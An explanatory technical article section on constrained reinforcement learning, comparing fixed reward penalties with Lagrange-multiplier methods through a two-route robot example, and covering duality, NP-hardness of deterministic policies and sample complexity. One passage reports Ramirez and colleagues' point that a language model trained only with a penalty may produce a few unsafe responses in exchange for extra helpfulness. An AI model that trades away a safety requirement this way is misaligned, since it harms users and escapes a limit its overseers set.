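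### Entropy bonuses and reference policies

PPO can also include an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for being random so that the agent keeps exploring. The robot's best feasible policy is random, so this bonus might seem to help.

Suppose the robot maximises expected reward plus w times its entropy. The best policy is then p = σ(4/w), which gives 0.98 for w = 1 and 0.73 for w = 4. As w grows, p approaches 0.5 from above, so no weight yields a feasible policy. At p = 0.2, the bonus increases p towards a violation because entropy is highest at p = 0.5.

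*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that entropy also speeds up convergence when the exact gradient is available. The robot would therefore approach its infeasible policy faster.

A penalty for diverging from a fixed reference policy can do more. Language-model training often uses one, and De Cooman and Suykens describe the general form, in which a "teacher" policy provides the reference. The agent maximises expected reward minus k times its KL divergence from the reference. For the robot, the solution is

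log(p/(1 − p)) = log(q/(1 − q)) + 4/k

where q is the reference policy's probability of taking the short route. The last term is always positive, so the trained robot takes the short route more often than the reference does.

With q = 0.1, a weight of 1 gives p = 0.86, a weight of 4 gives p = 0.23 and a weight of 5 gives p = 0.198. The last policy is feasible and close to the best one, but its compliance depends on the rewards and the reference policy. If the short route earned 14 instead of 10, the same weight would give p = 0.36. If the reference policy had q = 0.3, no weight would be large enough to satisfy the constraint.

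With a hard limit on divergence from a fixed reference, the bound on p doesn't depend on the size of the reward. By Pinsker's inequality, which Achiam and colleagues also use, the robot's p can differ from q by at most the square root of half the divergence. If q is 0.1 and the total divergence can't exceed 0.02, then p can't exceed 0.2. TRPO gives no such guarantee because its reference moves with every update.

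To guarantee compliance, the robot would have to stop at about p = 0.165 and would get a reward of 6.66 instead of 6.8. The designer also has to know the reference policy's cost and calculate the divergence limit from the cost limit. The method complies only because the designer has done this calculation by hand, and they would have to redo it if the cost limit changed.

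## What happens when the cost is subtracted from the reward

Unconstrained methods ignore the cost because it isn't part of the reward, so a designer might include it. At each step, the agent would receive r − λc instead of r, where λ is a fixed penalty weight. DQN or PPO could then maximise this reward unchanged. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) describes penalising failures this way as common practice, although designers usually choose the size of the penalty by rule of thumb.

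This is the main objection to Liu and colleagues' claim. If a suitable weight always existed and designers could find it, a limit on cost would just be part of reward design.

### The robot with a penalty weight

With a penalty weight, the short route is worth 10 − λ to the two-route robot and the long route is still worth 6. A policy that takes the short route with probability p has a penalised return of

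J_R − λJ_C = 6 + (4 − λ)p

| Penalty weight | Value of short route | Value of long route | Best policy | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Always short | 10 | 1 |
| 3.9 | 6.1 | 6 | Always short | 10 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | Every policy ties | 6 to 10 | 0 to 1 |
| 4.1 | 5.9 | 6 | Always long | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 6 | Always long | 6 | 0 |

The best feasible policy has p = 0.2 and earns 6.8, but no weight makes it the unique optimum. Weights below 4 produce a policy with five times the allowed cost, and weights above 4 produce one with zero cost.

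Changing the limit doesn't help. The tie occurs at λ = 4 for every limit between 0 and 1, even though the best feasible policy shifts from almost always long to almost always short as the limit rises. The weight sets an exchange rate between reward and cost, and this rate is the same whether the designer allows 50 or 900 crossings in 1,000 episodes.

At λ = 4, DQN's two estimates both approach 6, so a tiny estimation error decides which route the robot takes. For a policy-gradient method, the gradient is (4 − λ)p(1 − p), which is 0 for every p. Exact updates therefore leave p at its starting value. REINFORCE, which works from sampled returns, would make p drift at random.

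A weight close to the correct one doesn't help much either. If λ = 3.9 and p starts at 0.10, the robot exceeds its limit after about 68 updates instead of two, and p then keeps rising towards 1.

### Why the correct multiplier does not identify the policy

The correct multiplier is still 4, since ∇J_R = 4∇J_C at the robot's best feasible policy. A designer might conclude that any standard method could solve the problem with the reward r − λc once this multiplier is found.

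In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári calls this the "scalarization fallacy". Once λ is fixed, the penalised problem is an ordinary MDP and has a deterministic optimal policy, but the robot's best feasible policy is randomised. Even when λ is exactly right, the best feasible policy is only one of infinitely many solutions to the penalised problem, so solving that problem can return the wrong policy.

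To see what distinguishes the right one, include the limit in the formula:

L(p, λ) = J_R − λ(J_C − 0.2) = 6 + 4p − λ(p − 0.2)

At λ = 4 this equals 6.8 for every p. Now suppose an opponent sees the robot's policy and then chooses any λ ≥ 0 to minimise L.

| Probability of short route | L(p, λ) | Lowest value the opponent can force |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.4 + 0.1λ | 6.4, with λ = 0 |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 6.8, with any λ |
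| 0.5 | 8 − 0.3λ | None, since L falls forever as λ grows |

Only p = 0.2 guarantees 6.8. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice can expect to break even whatever she does, so always playing rock looks as good as any other strategy. But if she always plays rock, Bob could switch to paper and win every round. Alice can't work out her best strategy from Bob's alone, just as the robot can't work out how often to take the short route from the correct λ alone. Many constrained algorithms therefore keep adjusting λ during learning.

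The loss from a fixed weight can be much smaller in tasks with more decisions. Szepesvári cites a result from Altman's book that a finite CMDP with n constraints always has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states. With one constraint, an optimal agent can act deterministically in all but one state.

For the robot that passes two restricted areas, each shortcut adds 4 to the reward, and the costs are 1 and 0.1. With any λ between 4 and 40, the robot skips the first shortcut and takes the second, which adds 4 to its reward at a cost of 0.1. This is feasible, and its reward is only 0.4 lower than under the best feasible policy, which adds 4.4.

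### Solutions that no weight can reach

The robot's best policy ties for first place at λ = 4, but Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example where the right answer doesn't even tie. They argue against fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements in deep learning generally, where the aim is usually to minimise a loss.

Their example is to choose a number x between 0 and π/2 that minimises cos x, subject to sin x ≤ ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. Over this range the cosine falls as the sine rises, so the best choice is to go right up to the limit, at x = arcsin ε. The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x, where c is the penalty weight:

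- If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where the sine is 1 and the constraint fails.
- If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, which satisfies the constraint but has the largest possible loss.
- If c is exactly 1, the two ends tie, and everything between them is worse.

With ε = 0.2, the solution is x ≈ 0.201 and the correct multiplier is about 0.204. Using this multiplier as the penalty weight gives x = π/2 instead, where sin x is 1, five times the limit.

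A graph of the loss against the constrained quantity shows why. Each penalty weight sets the slope of a straight line, and minimising the penalised loss means moving that line up from below until it touches the curve. In this example the curve is a quarter circle that bulges away from the line, so the line can touch only its ends. Ramirez and colleagues give the general rule that a fixed weight reaches only points on the curve's convex envelope, which is roughly the shape of a string pulled tight underneath it. The designer would have to solve the constrained problem first to find out whether the curve bulges near the limit.

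This argument only partly applies to reinforcement learning, because an agent can toss a weighted coin at the start of each episode to choose between two policies. Its expected reward and cost are then weighted averages of those of the two policies, which fills in any bulge with a straight line. If every stochastic policy is available, the worst that can happen is a tie like the robot's.

If the agent must be deterministic, as DQN normally is, there may be no weight λ that selects the best feasible policy. Suppose the robot also has a middle route with a reward of 6.5 and a cost of 0.2. Always taking this route is the best deterministic policy that meets the constraint. But it scores higher than the long route only if λ is below 2.5, and higher than the short route only if λ is above 4.375, so no weight selects it. If the middle route earned 7 instead, any weight between 3.75 and 5 would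 work. A neural network that cannot represent every stochastic policy may have a similar problem.

### Choosing the weight

Even when a suitable weight exists, the designer has to find it. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out that a suitable weight depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which are usually unknown (they also give a monitoring task that no fixed weights can solve). Ramirez and colleagues add that a weight has no meaning on its own, because it converts between quantities in different units. A weight that works for one task may fail on another, and with several constraints the designer has to choose all the weights together.

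In one example, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be 0. A search that repeatedly halved the range of possible penalty weights took seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of that target.

In a second experiment, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. The weight that came closest to the target met the requirement with 74% accuracy, while a method that adjusted the weight during training reached 84% accuracy at the target. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search between weights of 1 and 2.15 might well have found a suitable value.

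Neither experiment involved reinforcement learning, where the evidence is similar but less detailed. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and required the return to stay close enough to its unpenalised level. In a navigation task called CarGoal, no weight kept the return high enough, so the paper used 0.3, the smallest. A weight can also be too small. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), weights of 0.1 and 0.2 led to high constraint violations, and the paper's adaptive method did better than the fixed weights tested.

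Ramirez and colleagues also object that a penalty makes it easier to relax a requirement without appearing to. Others can check a limit, and raising it is a visible decision, whereas lowering a penalty looks like routine tuning. They give the example of a language model that must produce no unsafe responses. If its training only penalises unsafe responses, the model may end up producing a few in return for being slightly more helpful, although nobody decided to allow this.

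The robot's designer could make the same change without noticing. Lowering λ from 4.5 to 3.5 takes the robot from no crossings to a crossing in every episode. With λ at 4.5, raising the short route's reward from 10 to 14 would have the same effect, but a limit of 0.2 would still mean one crossing in five episodes.

This objection doesn't apply if the designer has no firm limit in mind. Someone who wants a robot to save energy but would accept a higher energy bill for faster deliveries wants a trade-off, which a penalty weight expresses directly. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for such preferences. They also acknowledge that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that a model which satisfies a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data, though a penalty doesn't remove that risk either.

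### When a penalty is enough

Penalties work much better when no cost is acceptable. If the robot's limit is 0, the only feasible policy is to always take the long route, and any λ above 4 makes that the single best policy. Weights of 5, 50 and 5,000 all lead to the same policy, so the designer doesn't need to tune λ precisely and can use an existing algorithm without changing it.

Massiani and colleagues prove a general version of this for systems that respond predictably to each action and must never enter certain failure states. If the system starts somewhere from which it can avoid failure forever, there is always a finite penalty that makes the optimal policies safe, and these policies get as much reward as any safe policy can. In theory, every larger penalty works too. Since the limit is 0, the agent has no allowed cost that an excessive penalty could discourage it from using.

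The smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to calculate, because it depends on the rewards, the discount factor and how the system behaves. Suppose the short route led unavoidably to a failure 100 steps later, and the penalty applied only then. With γ = 0.99, the penalty would be discounted to 37% of its full size when the robot chose its route, so it would have to exceed about 11, not 4, to cancel the extra reward.

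A designer who doesn't know the smallest sufficient penalty might just choose a huge one. Massiani and colleagues warn that this can lead to poor exploration or numerical difficulties. Suppose the robot, still with a limit of 0, has another route through a narrow gate beside the restricted area. This route earns 9 and costs nothing if the robot steers well, but an untrained robot strays into the area once in every ten attempts. While it is learning, the gate is worth 9 − 0.1λ on average:

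- With λ = 10, the gate is worth 8, which is more than the 6 for the long route. The robot keeps using it and has a chance to improve its steering.
- With λ = 1,000, the gate is worth −91. The robot gives up on it before it has learned to steer.

Any weight above 30 makes the gate look worse than the long route. In both cases the best policy after training would use the gate, but with the larger weight the robot may never learn this.

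A large weight also makes values harder to estimate. With λ = 1,000, a network has to represent values from −990 to 9, and mistakes about the rare crossings can dominate its squared error. The network may then learn little about the difference between 6 and 9, which determines the choice between the two safe routes.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of simulated benchmark tasks, comes with similar advice that a high starting value for an adaptive multiplier makes exploration safer but may prevent the agent from completing its task. However, large penalties don't always cause problems. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) introduced USL, a method with a fixed penalty factor. When the factor was too small, the cost sometimes failed to settle, but all sufficiently large factors gave almost identical learning curves.

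### Penalising only the excess

A fixed weight can even solve the robot's original problem, with a limit of 0.2, if the designer penalises only the cost above the limit:

J_R − κ max(0, J_C − 0.2)

Up to p = 0.2 there is no penalty, so a higher p is better. Beyond that, each extra 0.1 of p adds 0.4 to the reward and 0.1κ to the penalty, where κ is the penalty's weight, so for any κ above 4 the best policy is exactly p = 0.2. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such methods from their criticism because they count them as proper constrained optimisation.

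But this penalty depends on the expected cost of the whole policy, so the environment couldn't return it as a reward after a crossing. The algorithm has to estimate that cost and compare it with the limit, which means it is no longer an unconstrained method.

If the limit applies to the total cost of each episode, the designer can still put the penalty into the reward, but the state has to include the remaining budget so that the reward can depend on whether the episode has gone over its limit. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves that large enough penalties for going over the limit keep the probability of a violation below any chosen level.

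Suppose every episode that violates the constraint is penalised by at least K. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty must score at least as high as the best policy that never violates the constraint, so its expected penalty can't exceed the most that violations could add to the reward. For the robot, this is 10 − 6 = 4, so the probability of a crossing is at most 4/K, or at most 0.2 when K = 20.

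The result guarantees a feasible policy but not the best one. With K = 20, the robot never crosses and earns 6. An even harsher version gives a reward of minus infinity once the agent has broken the constraint. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) attributes this version to Sootla and colleagues, but uses a penalty of limited size because its mathematical analysis requires one.

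### The reward hypothesis

The dispute over penalties is part of a broader dispute about what rewards can express. Richard Sutton, co-author of a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If this reward hypothesis is right, a separate cost signal should never be necessary. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints.

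Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked exactly when it holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a record of what the agent observed and did. They prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if these preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from the standard theory of rational choice by von Neumann and Morgenstern:

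- **Completeness:** any two distributions are comparable, even if the verdict is indifference.
- **Transitivity:** preferences don't go round in circles.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth requires, roughly, that adding the same step to the start of two histories scales the difference between their values by a discount factor that depends only on that step.

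Constraints can violate independence, which requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate. Bowling and colleagues give a two-decision example in which a constrained objective breaks this rule, and the robot's constrained objective breaks it too. The designer prefers the policy with p = 0.2 to always taking the short route, because the latter exceeds the limit. Suppose the robot follows one of these policies in a fifth of episodes and takes the long route in the rest. With the first policy, it crosses 4% of the time and earns 6.16. With the second, it crosses 20% of the time, which the limit allows, and earns 6.8, so the designer now prefers the second.

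A defender of the hypothesis could reply that this preference is the real problem, and that the designer should set a penalty matching the harm each crossing does and accept however many crossings result. This is reasonable when the limit of 0.2 is only a rough substitute for such a penalty. It is less convincing when the limit comes from outside, such as from a regulation or a contract, because the designer may have no penalty in mind and no authority to set one.

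A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that such a reward can rank all policies in the same order as an objective over several signals only if that objective amounts to a fixed weighting of them. Maximising one signal subject to a limit on another does not amount to a fixed weighting, except in special cases such as a limit that every policy satisfies.

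Any fixed rewards for the robot's two routes give a score of the form a + bp, which rises with p, falls with p or stays the same. No such score can reproduce the constrained ranking, which rises up to p = 0.2 and then drops because every policy beyond the limit is worse than every feasible one.

Requiring a reward to rank every policy correctly is a strict test. Skalse and Abate note that if a task is defined only by a single desired policy, a Markovian reward can express it whenever that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They prefer the stricter definition because learning in complex environments rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. The robot's task fails even the easier test, because its best policy is random and no straight line has its only maximum at p = 0.2.

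The same problem arises with other goals about how often an agent does something. If the robot should use both routes equally often, no fixed rewards for the two routes make p = 0.5 the only best choice.

The hypothesis can also be defended by giving the agent a richer state. Suppose the robot remembers whether it took the short route in any of the last four episodes, and the reward for the short route is 10 if it didn't and −1,000 if it did. The robot then maximises its long-run average reward by taking the short route exactly once every five episodes, for an average reward of 6.8 and an average cost of 0.2. This is an ordinary reward with a deterministic best policy, but the designer has to build the limit into both the reward and the robot's memory. If the limit changed to 0.25, the robot would have to remember three episodes instead of four.

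## How the constraint changes the optimisation problem

The first difficulty Liu, Halev and Liu identify is that a constraint turns policy learning into a constrained optimisation problem, which they call more complex than maximising reward alone. For a small task with known transition probabilities, the constraint adds little difficulty. The problem becomes much harder if the designer requires a deterministic policy, or if the agent has to learn from experience and the policy it returns must not exceed the limit even slightly.

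### The CMDP as a linear programme

A policy gives a probability for each action in each state. One can also describe it by how often the agent ends up taking each action in each state. This description is the policy's occupancy measure:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t)

The sum runs over all steps t, starting from 0. Later visits count for less, as later rewards do. The factor 1 − γ makes all the occupancies add up to 1. With γ = 0.9, an action that the agent takes only at step 0 has an occupancy of 0.1. If the agent takes it again in the same state at step 10, the occupancy rises to 0.135.

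Expected return and expected cost are then weighted sums of the occupancies:

J_R = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ)

J_C = Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ)

An agent can act in a state only as often as it gets there, so the occupancies also have to satisfy one equation for each state s:

Σ x(s, a) = (1 − γ)ρ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

Here ρ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The left side is how often the agent acts in s, and the right side adds up the ways of reaching s. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains that any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations are the occupancy measure of some policy. Dividing x(s, a) by its sum over all actions in s gives the probability that this policy chooses a in s. Remembering earlier steps brings no advantage, because every policy with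 memory has the same occupancy measure as some policy without it.

The designer can now look for the best x instead of the best policy. The objective, the equations and the limit on J_C are all linear in x, so this is a linear programme, a type of problem that general methods can solve efficiently. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such methods can solve it for moderate numbers of states and actions. Removing the limit gives the linear programme for an unconstrained MDP. For a robot on a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves, the unconstrained programme has 400 variables and 100 equations, and the limit on J_C adds one inequality.

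The two-route robot has one state and makes one decision, so x is just the probability of taking the short route:

maximise 10x + 6(1 − x), subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.2

The solution is again x = 0.2, with an expected reward of 6.8. The limit's multiplier is 4, which means that the expected reward rises at a rate of 4 per unit increase in the limit.

The linear programme also explains why an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most n states when there are n cost limits. If a linear programme has an optimal solution, it has one with no more non-zero variables than constraints (not counting the non-negativity constraints). A CMDP with S states and n cost limits has S + n constraints. Every state the agent visits needs at least one action with non-zero occupancy, which leaves at most n extra actions, so the policy randomises in at most n states.

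The agent may still have to randomise many times, because a memoryless policy that randomises in a state makes a new random choice each time the agent returns there. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) describes optimal policies for which the number of constraints limits how much the agent randomises over a whole episode.

The linear programme requires the transition probabilities and a variable for every state-action pair. A drone with ten sensors that each give one of 100 readings has 10²⁰ possible states, far too many to list. The constraint doesn't cause this difficulty, since the unconstrained linear programme would be just as impossible to write down.

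### Why there is no duality gap

For tasks that are too large for a linear programme, many algorithms use Lagrange multipliers instead. Suppose the robot may exceed its limit but pays λ for each unit of expected cost above 0.2 and receives λ for each unit below. The most it can earn is

g(λ) = the largest value of 6 + 4p − λ(p − 0.2) over all p from 0 to 1

The penalty never lowers a feasible policy's return, so that policy's return in the original problem can't exceed g(λ). Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on the best feasible return.

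| Multiplier | Robot's best response | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always short | 10 |
| 2 | Always short | 8.4 |
| 4 | Every policy ties | 6.8 |
| 6 | Always long | 7.2 |
| 10 | Always long | 8 |

The dual problem is to find the smallest of these upper bounds. The duality gap is the difference between this smallest bound and the best feasible return. For the robot, both values are 6.8, so the gap is 0.

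A gap of 0 is normal for convex problems, in which the average of any two feasible solutions is also feasible and scores at least as well as the two do on average. But CMDPs are generally not convex in the policy. Suppose the robot makes two decisions on its way to the restricted area. It turns off the main road with probability p₁ and then, at a gate, enters the area with probability p₂. Entering adds 4 to the reward and 1 to the cost, and turning back at the gate changes neither. The expected cost is p₁p₂, and the limit is again 0.2.

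| Policy | Turns off (p₁) | Enters at the gate (p₂) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Average of the visits | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.2 |

Policies A and B are both feasible, but averaging their probabilities gives a policy that breaks the limit, while averaging their visits gives one that stays within it. In 100 episodes, A reaches the gate 100 times and B reaches it 20 times, and each enters the area 20 times. The average is 60 arrivals and 20 entries, so the robot should enter on one in three arrivals at the gate. The problem is convex in the occupancy measure but not in the policy's probabilities.

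Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, use this fact to prove that the gap is 0 for CMDPs in general, including those with continuous states and actions. Their proof has three main steps:

1. Consider the best return as a function of the limit. For the robot this is 6 + 4d, up to a maximum of 10.
2. Take the best policies for two different limits and average their occupancy measures. Some policy has this average as its occupancy measure, and its return and cost are the averages of theirs. The best return at the average limit is therefore at least the average of the two best returns, so the function's graph never sags below a straight line between two of its points.
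3. For a graph of this shape, there is a straight line that touches it at the chosen limit and lies on or above it everywhere else. The slope of this line is a multiplier λ for which g(λ) equals the best feasible return.

The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that some policy stays strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). Without Slater's condition, the line in step 3 might have to be vertical. Finite CMDPs don't need the condition, because a linear programme with an optimal solution never has a duality gap. The earlier example of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.2 has no such averaging step, and its best feasible loss is 0.98 while its dual value is only 0.8.

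If the robot's policy must be deterministic, the averaging step fails too. The best feasible return falls to 6 while the dual value stays at 6.8, which leaves a gap of 0.8. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that the gap disappears again for deterministic policies in continuous spaces, provided no single state has positive probability. The same kind of condition let the robot use the air temperature in place of a random choice.

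Neural networks can't represent every policy exactly, but the resulting loss can be small. Paternain and colleagues prove that if a network can approximate any policy to within ε, the error in its occupancy measure is at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a policy error of 0.001 could cause an error of up to 0.1 in the occupancy measure. The result guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that they will be found in training.

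Slater's condition also helps with the search for the multiplier. The Slater constant is the limit minus the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve, which is 0.2 for the robot. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, give a standard result that the best multiplier is at most

(best feasible return − return of the cautious policy) / (how far the cautious policy stays below the limit)

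For the robot, this bound is (6.8 − 6)/0.2 = 4, which equals the multiplier. An algorithm can therefore search only a finite range of multipliers, although the range may be wide when the Slater constant is small.

The problem can still be hard to solve when the duality gap is zero. Paternain and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't give a method for solving it, because calculating g(λ) for even one λ means solving a full reinforcement learning problem. The best multiplier also may not identify the best policy, as the tie at λ = 4 showed.

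Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a larger example in which an agent moves between a central area and two regions. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible in the centre. From the centre it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the centre. The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability at every step, and so spends a third of its time in each of the three places. There is again no duality gap, but any fixed weighting of the three places has an optimal deterministic policy, which always leaves the centre for the same region and neglects the other.

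### Deterministic policies

The problem can be written as a linear programme because the policy is allowed to choose actions at random. A deterministic policy may have non-zero occupancy for only one action in each state, and this requirement isn't linear.

Szepesvári's proof that checking feasibility is NP-hard for deterministic policies uses the search for a round trip that visits every point exactly once, known as the Hamiltonian cycle problem. It turns any network of N points joined by one-way links into a CMDP:

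1. Each point is a state, and the links leaving it are the available actions.
2. The agent starts at a chosen point and receives a signal of 1 whenever it leaves that point. All other steps give 0, and γ is 0.5.
3. The constraints require the discounted total of this signal to be exactly 1/(1 − 0.5ᴺ).

An agent with a deterministic policy always leaves a given point by the same link. If it returns to its starting point after m steps, it repeats the same loop forever and its total is 1/(1 − 0.5ᵐ). It can't have visited any other point twice on the way, because it would then have been stuck in a smaller loop and never come back. So the total has the required value only if m = N, which means the agent has visited every point.

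With four points, and no links from a point to itself, the possible totals are:

| Path from the starting point | Discounted total |
|---|---|
| Never returns | 1 |
| Returns every 2 steps | 1.333 |
| Returns every 3 steps | 1.143 |
| Returns every 4 steps | 1.067 |

An efficient test for feasible deterministic policies would therefore also be an efficient test for round trips, which nobody has found. A stochastic policy can avoid the problem. If the network has a two-step loop and a path that never returns, mixing them in the right proportions gives an average total of 1.067, whether or not a round trip exists.

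The proof needs two constraints, one that the total is at least 1.067 and one that it is at most 1.067. With a single limit on expected cost, feasibility is easy to check even for deterministic policies. The designer solves an ordinary unconstrained problem to find the lowest possible cost, then compares it with the limit.

Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with a single constraint, according to McMahan's *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024). Feinberg's *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) had already shown that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard for discounted problems with constraints.

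Choosing the best policy is harder than finding a feasible one. For example, a robot passes three restricted areas and can take a shortcut through each. The shortcuts add 7, 5 and 5 to its reward and have costs of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, with a limit of 1 on the total cost. A stochastic policy can start with the shortcut that gives the most reward per unit of cost. It always takes the first shortcut and uses the remaining 0.4 by taking the second 80% of the time, so it gains 11 on average. A deterministic policy that takes the first shortcut gains only 7, because adding another would exceed the limit. The best deterministic policy takes the other two shortcuts and gains 10.

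This is the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. With three areas there are eight combinations to check, but with 30 there are more than a billion.

McMahan shows that an efficient algorithm can get as close as desired to the best deterministic policy, which had been an open question for nearly 25 years. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem and with the accuracy required. His algorithm reverses the problem and asks for the lowest cost at which the agent can earn a given amount:

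| Required gain in reward | Lowest cost |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 1.1 |
| 17 | 1.6 |

The best policy within a limit of 1 is the one for a gain of 10. In a task with several steps, the agent treats the amount it still has to earn as part of its state. When it acts, it also decides how much it must earn from each possible next state so that the average is high enough.

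The number of possible amounts can grow exponentially, so McMahan rounds them. The rounding may lose a little reward, but it doesn't affect whether the policy is feasible. Earlier efficient methods for expected costs could match the best reward, but only with policies that might exceed the limit.

His algorithm handles one limit on expected cost, or one limit that must hold in every possible episode. Even approximating a solution is provably intractable with two or more such constraints, or with a single constraint on the probability of a violation.

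Using several discount factors can make the problem hard even if the policy may be stochastic. For example, a designer might want to limit both energy use over the next few minutes and wear over several years, and discount the second much less. The same policy then has a different occupancy measure for each discount factor, and the condition that these measures all come from one policy isn't linear. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a 2000 theorem by Feinberg that checking feasibility is NP-hard for CMDPs with m states and 2m − 1 constraints, each with its own discount factor. A task with ten states would need 19 constraints for the theorem to apply, so the theorem doesn't show that a task with two or three discount factors is hard.

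### How many episodes the agent needs

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to estimate them from experience, and the constraint may increase the number of episodes it needs. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, calculate this number for tasks with one limit and a finite number of states. Their results use five quantities:

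- S is the number of states and A the number of actions.
- H is the number of steps in an episode. Reward and cost are between 0 and 1 at each step, so their totals are at most H.
- ε is the error that the designer will accept.
- ζ is the Slater constant.

They consider two versions of the task. In both, the returned policy's expected reward must be within ε of the best feasible policy's. In the relaxed version, its expected cost may exceed the limit by up to ε, while in the strict version it may not exceed the limit at all. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs this many episodes to succeed with high probability:

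relaxed: SAH³/ε²

strict: SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²)

The relaxed figure matches a known lower bound for unconstrained problems. No algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case even without a constraint, so at this level of detail the constraint does not increase the figure.

The strict version requires H²/ζ² times as many episodes. With H = 10 and ζ = 0.5, the ratio is 100/0.25 = 400. For the robot on a grid of 100 squares with four moves and an error of 0.5, the formulas give 1.6 million episodes for the relaxed version and 640 million for the strict one. If the most cautious policy could stay only 0.05 below the limit (ζ = 0.05), the ratio would be 40,000. These formulas describe how the number of episodes grows in the worst case, so they don't predict how long a particular robot would take to train.

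The extra factor comes from the safety margin. Because the agent's estimate of the cost is never exact, the algorithm aims for a slightly lower limit, d − Δ. Lowering the limit reduces the reward. One way to meet the lower limit is to follow the most cautious policy in a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes and the best feasible policy in the rest, which loses at most HΔ/ζ. To keep this loss to half of the allowed error, Liu, Li and Yang set

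Δ = ζε/(2H)

In the grid example, the margin is 0.5 × 0.5/20 = 0.0125. The agent has to estimate its cost to within this margin in the strict version, whereas the relaxed version allows an error of 0.25. The strict version therefore needs estimates 20 times as accurate. Since random errors shrink with the square root of the number of episodes, this takes 400 times as many episodes.

A designer could avoid the extra episodes by using a larger margin and accepting a lower reward. With a margin of 0.1 instead of 0.0125, the agent could tolerate a cost error eight times as large, but the upper bound on lost reward would rise from 0.25 to 2, out of a maximum return of 10.

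No algorithm could remove the factor of H²/ζ² in general. Liu, Li and Yang compare their strict result with a lower bound for agents that have a simulator and can try any action in any state. An agent that has to reach each state by itself can't have an easier task, so the lower bound applies to it too. Their algorithm matches this bound.

The constraint also makes proofs harder, because standard proofs for unconstrained problems rely on the optimal policy remaining optimal from every later step, which need not be true in a CMDP. Liu, Li and Yang avoid this problem by using a Lagrange multiplier, since for any fixed multiplier the agent can again plan backwards from the end of the episode.

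The algorithm needs the Slater constant as an input, which a designer who doesn't know the environment may not have. The guarantee applies only to the policy that the algorithm returns, which is a mixture of all the policies it tried. Individual policies may exceed the limit during learning.

Both formulas grow with the number of states, so they are of little use for a robot with a camera. Zhou and colleagues study tasks in which a small number of features, which the agent has to learn, determines how the environment responds. Their results depend on the number of features and actions instead of states. For the returned policies, the average shortfall in reward and the average excess cost over K rounds both shrink in proportion to 1/√K, so halving them takes four times as many rounds, as in the relaxed formula. However, their proof assumes that the agent chooses from a finite set of candidate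 models that includes the true one, and a designer who uses a neural network usually can't check this assumption.

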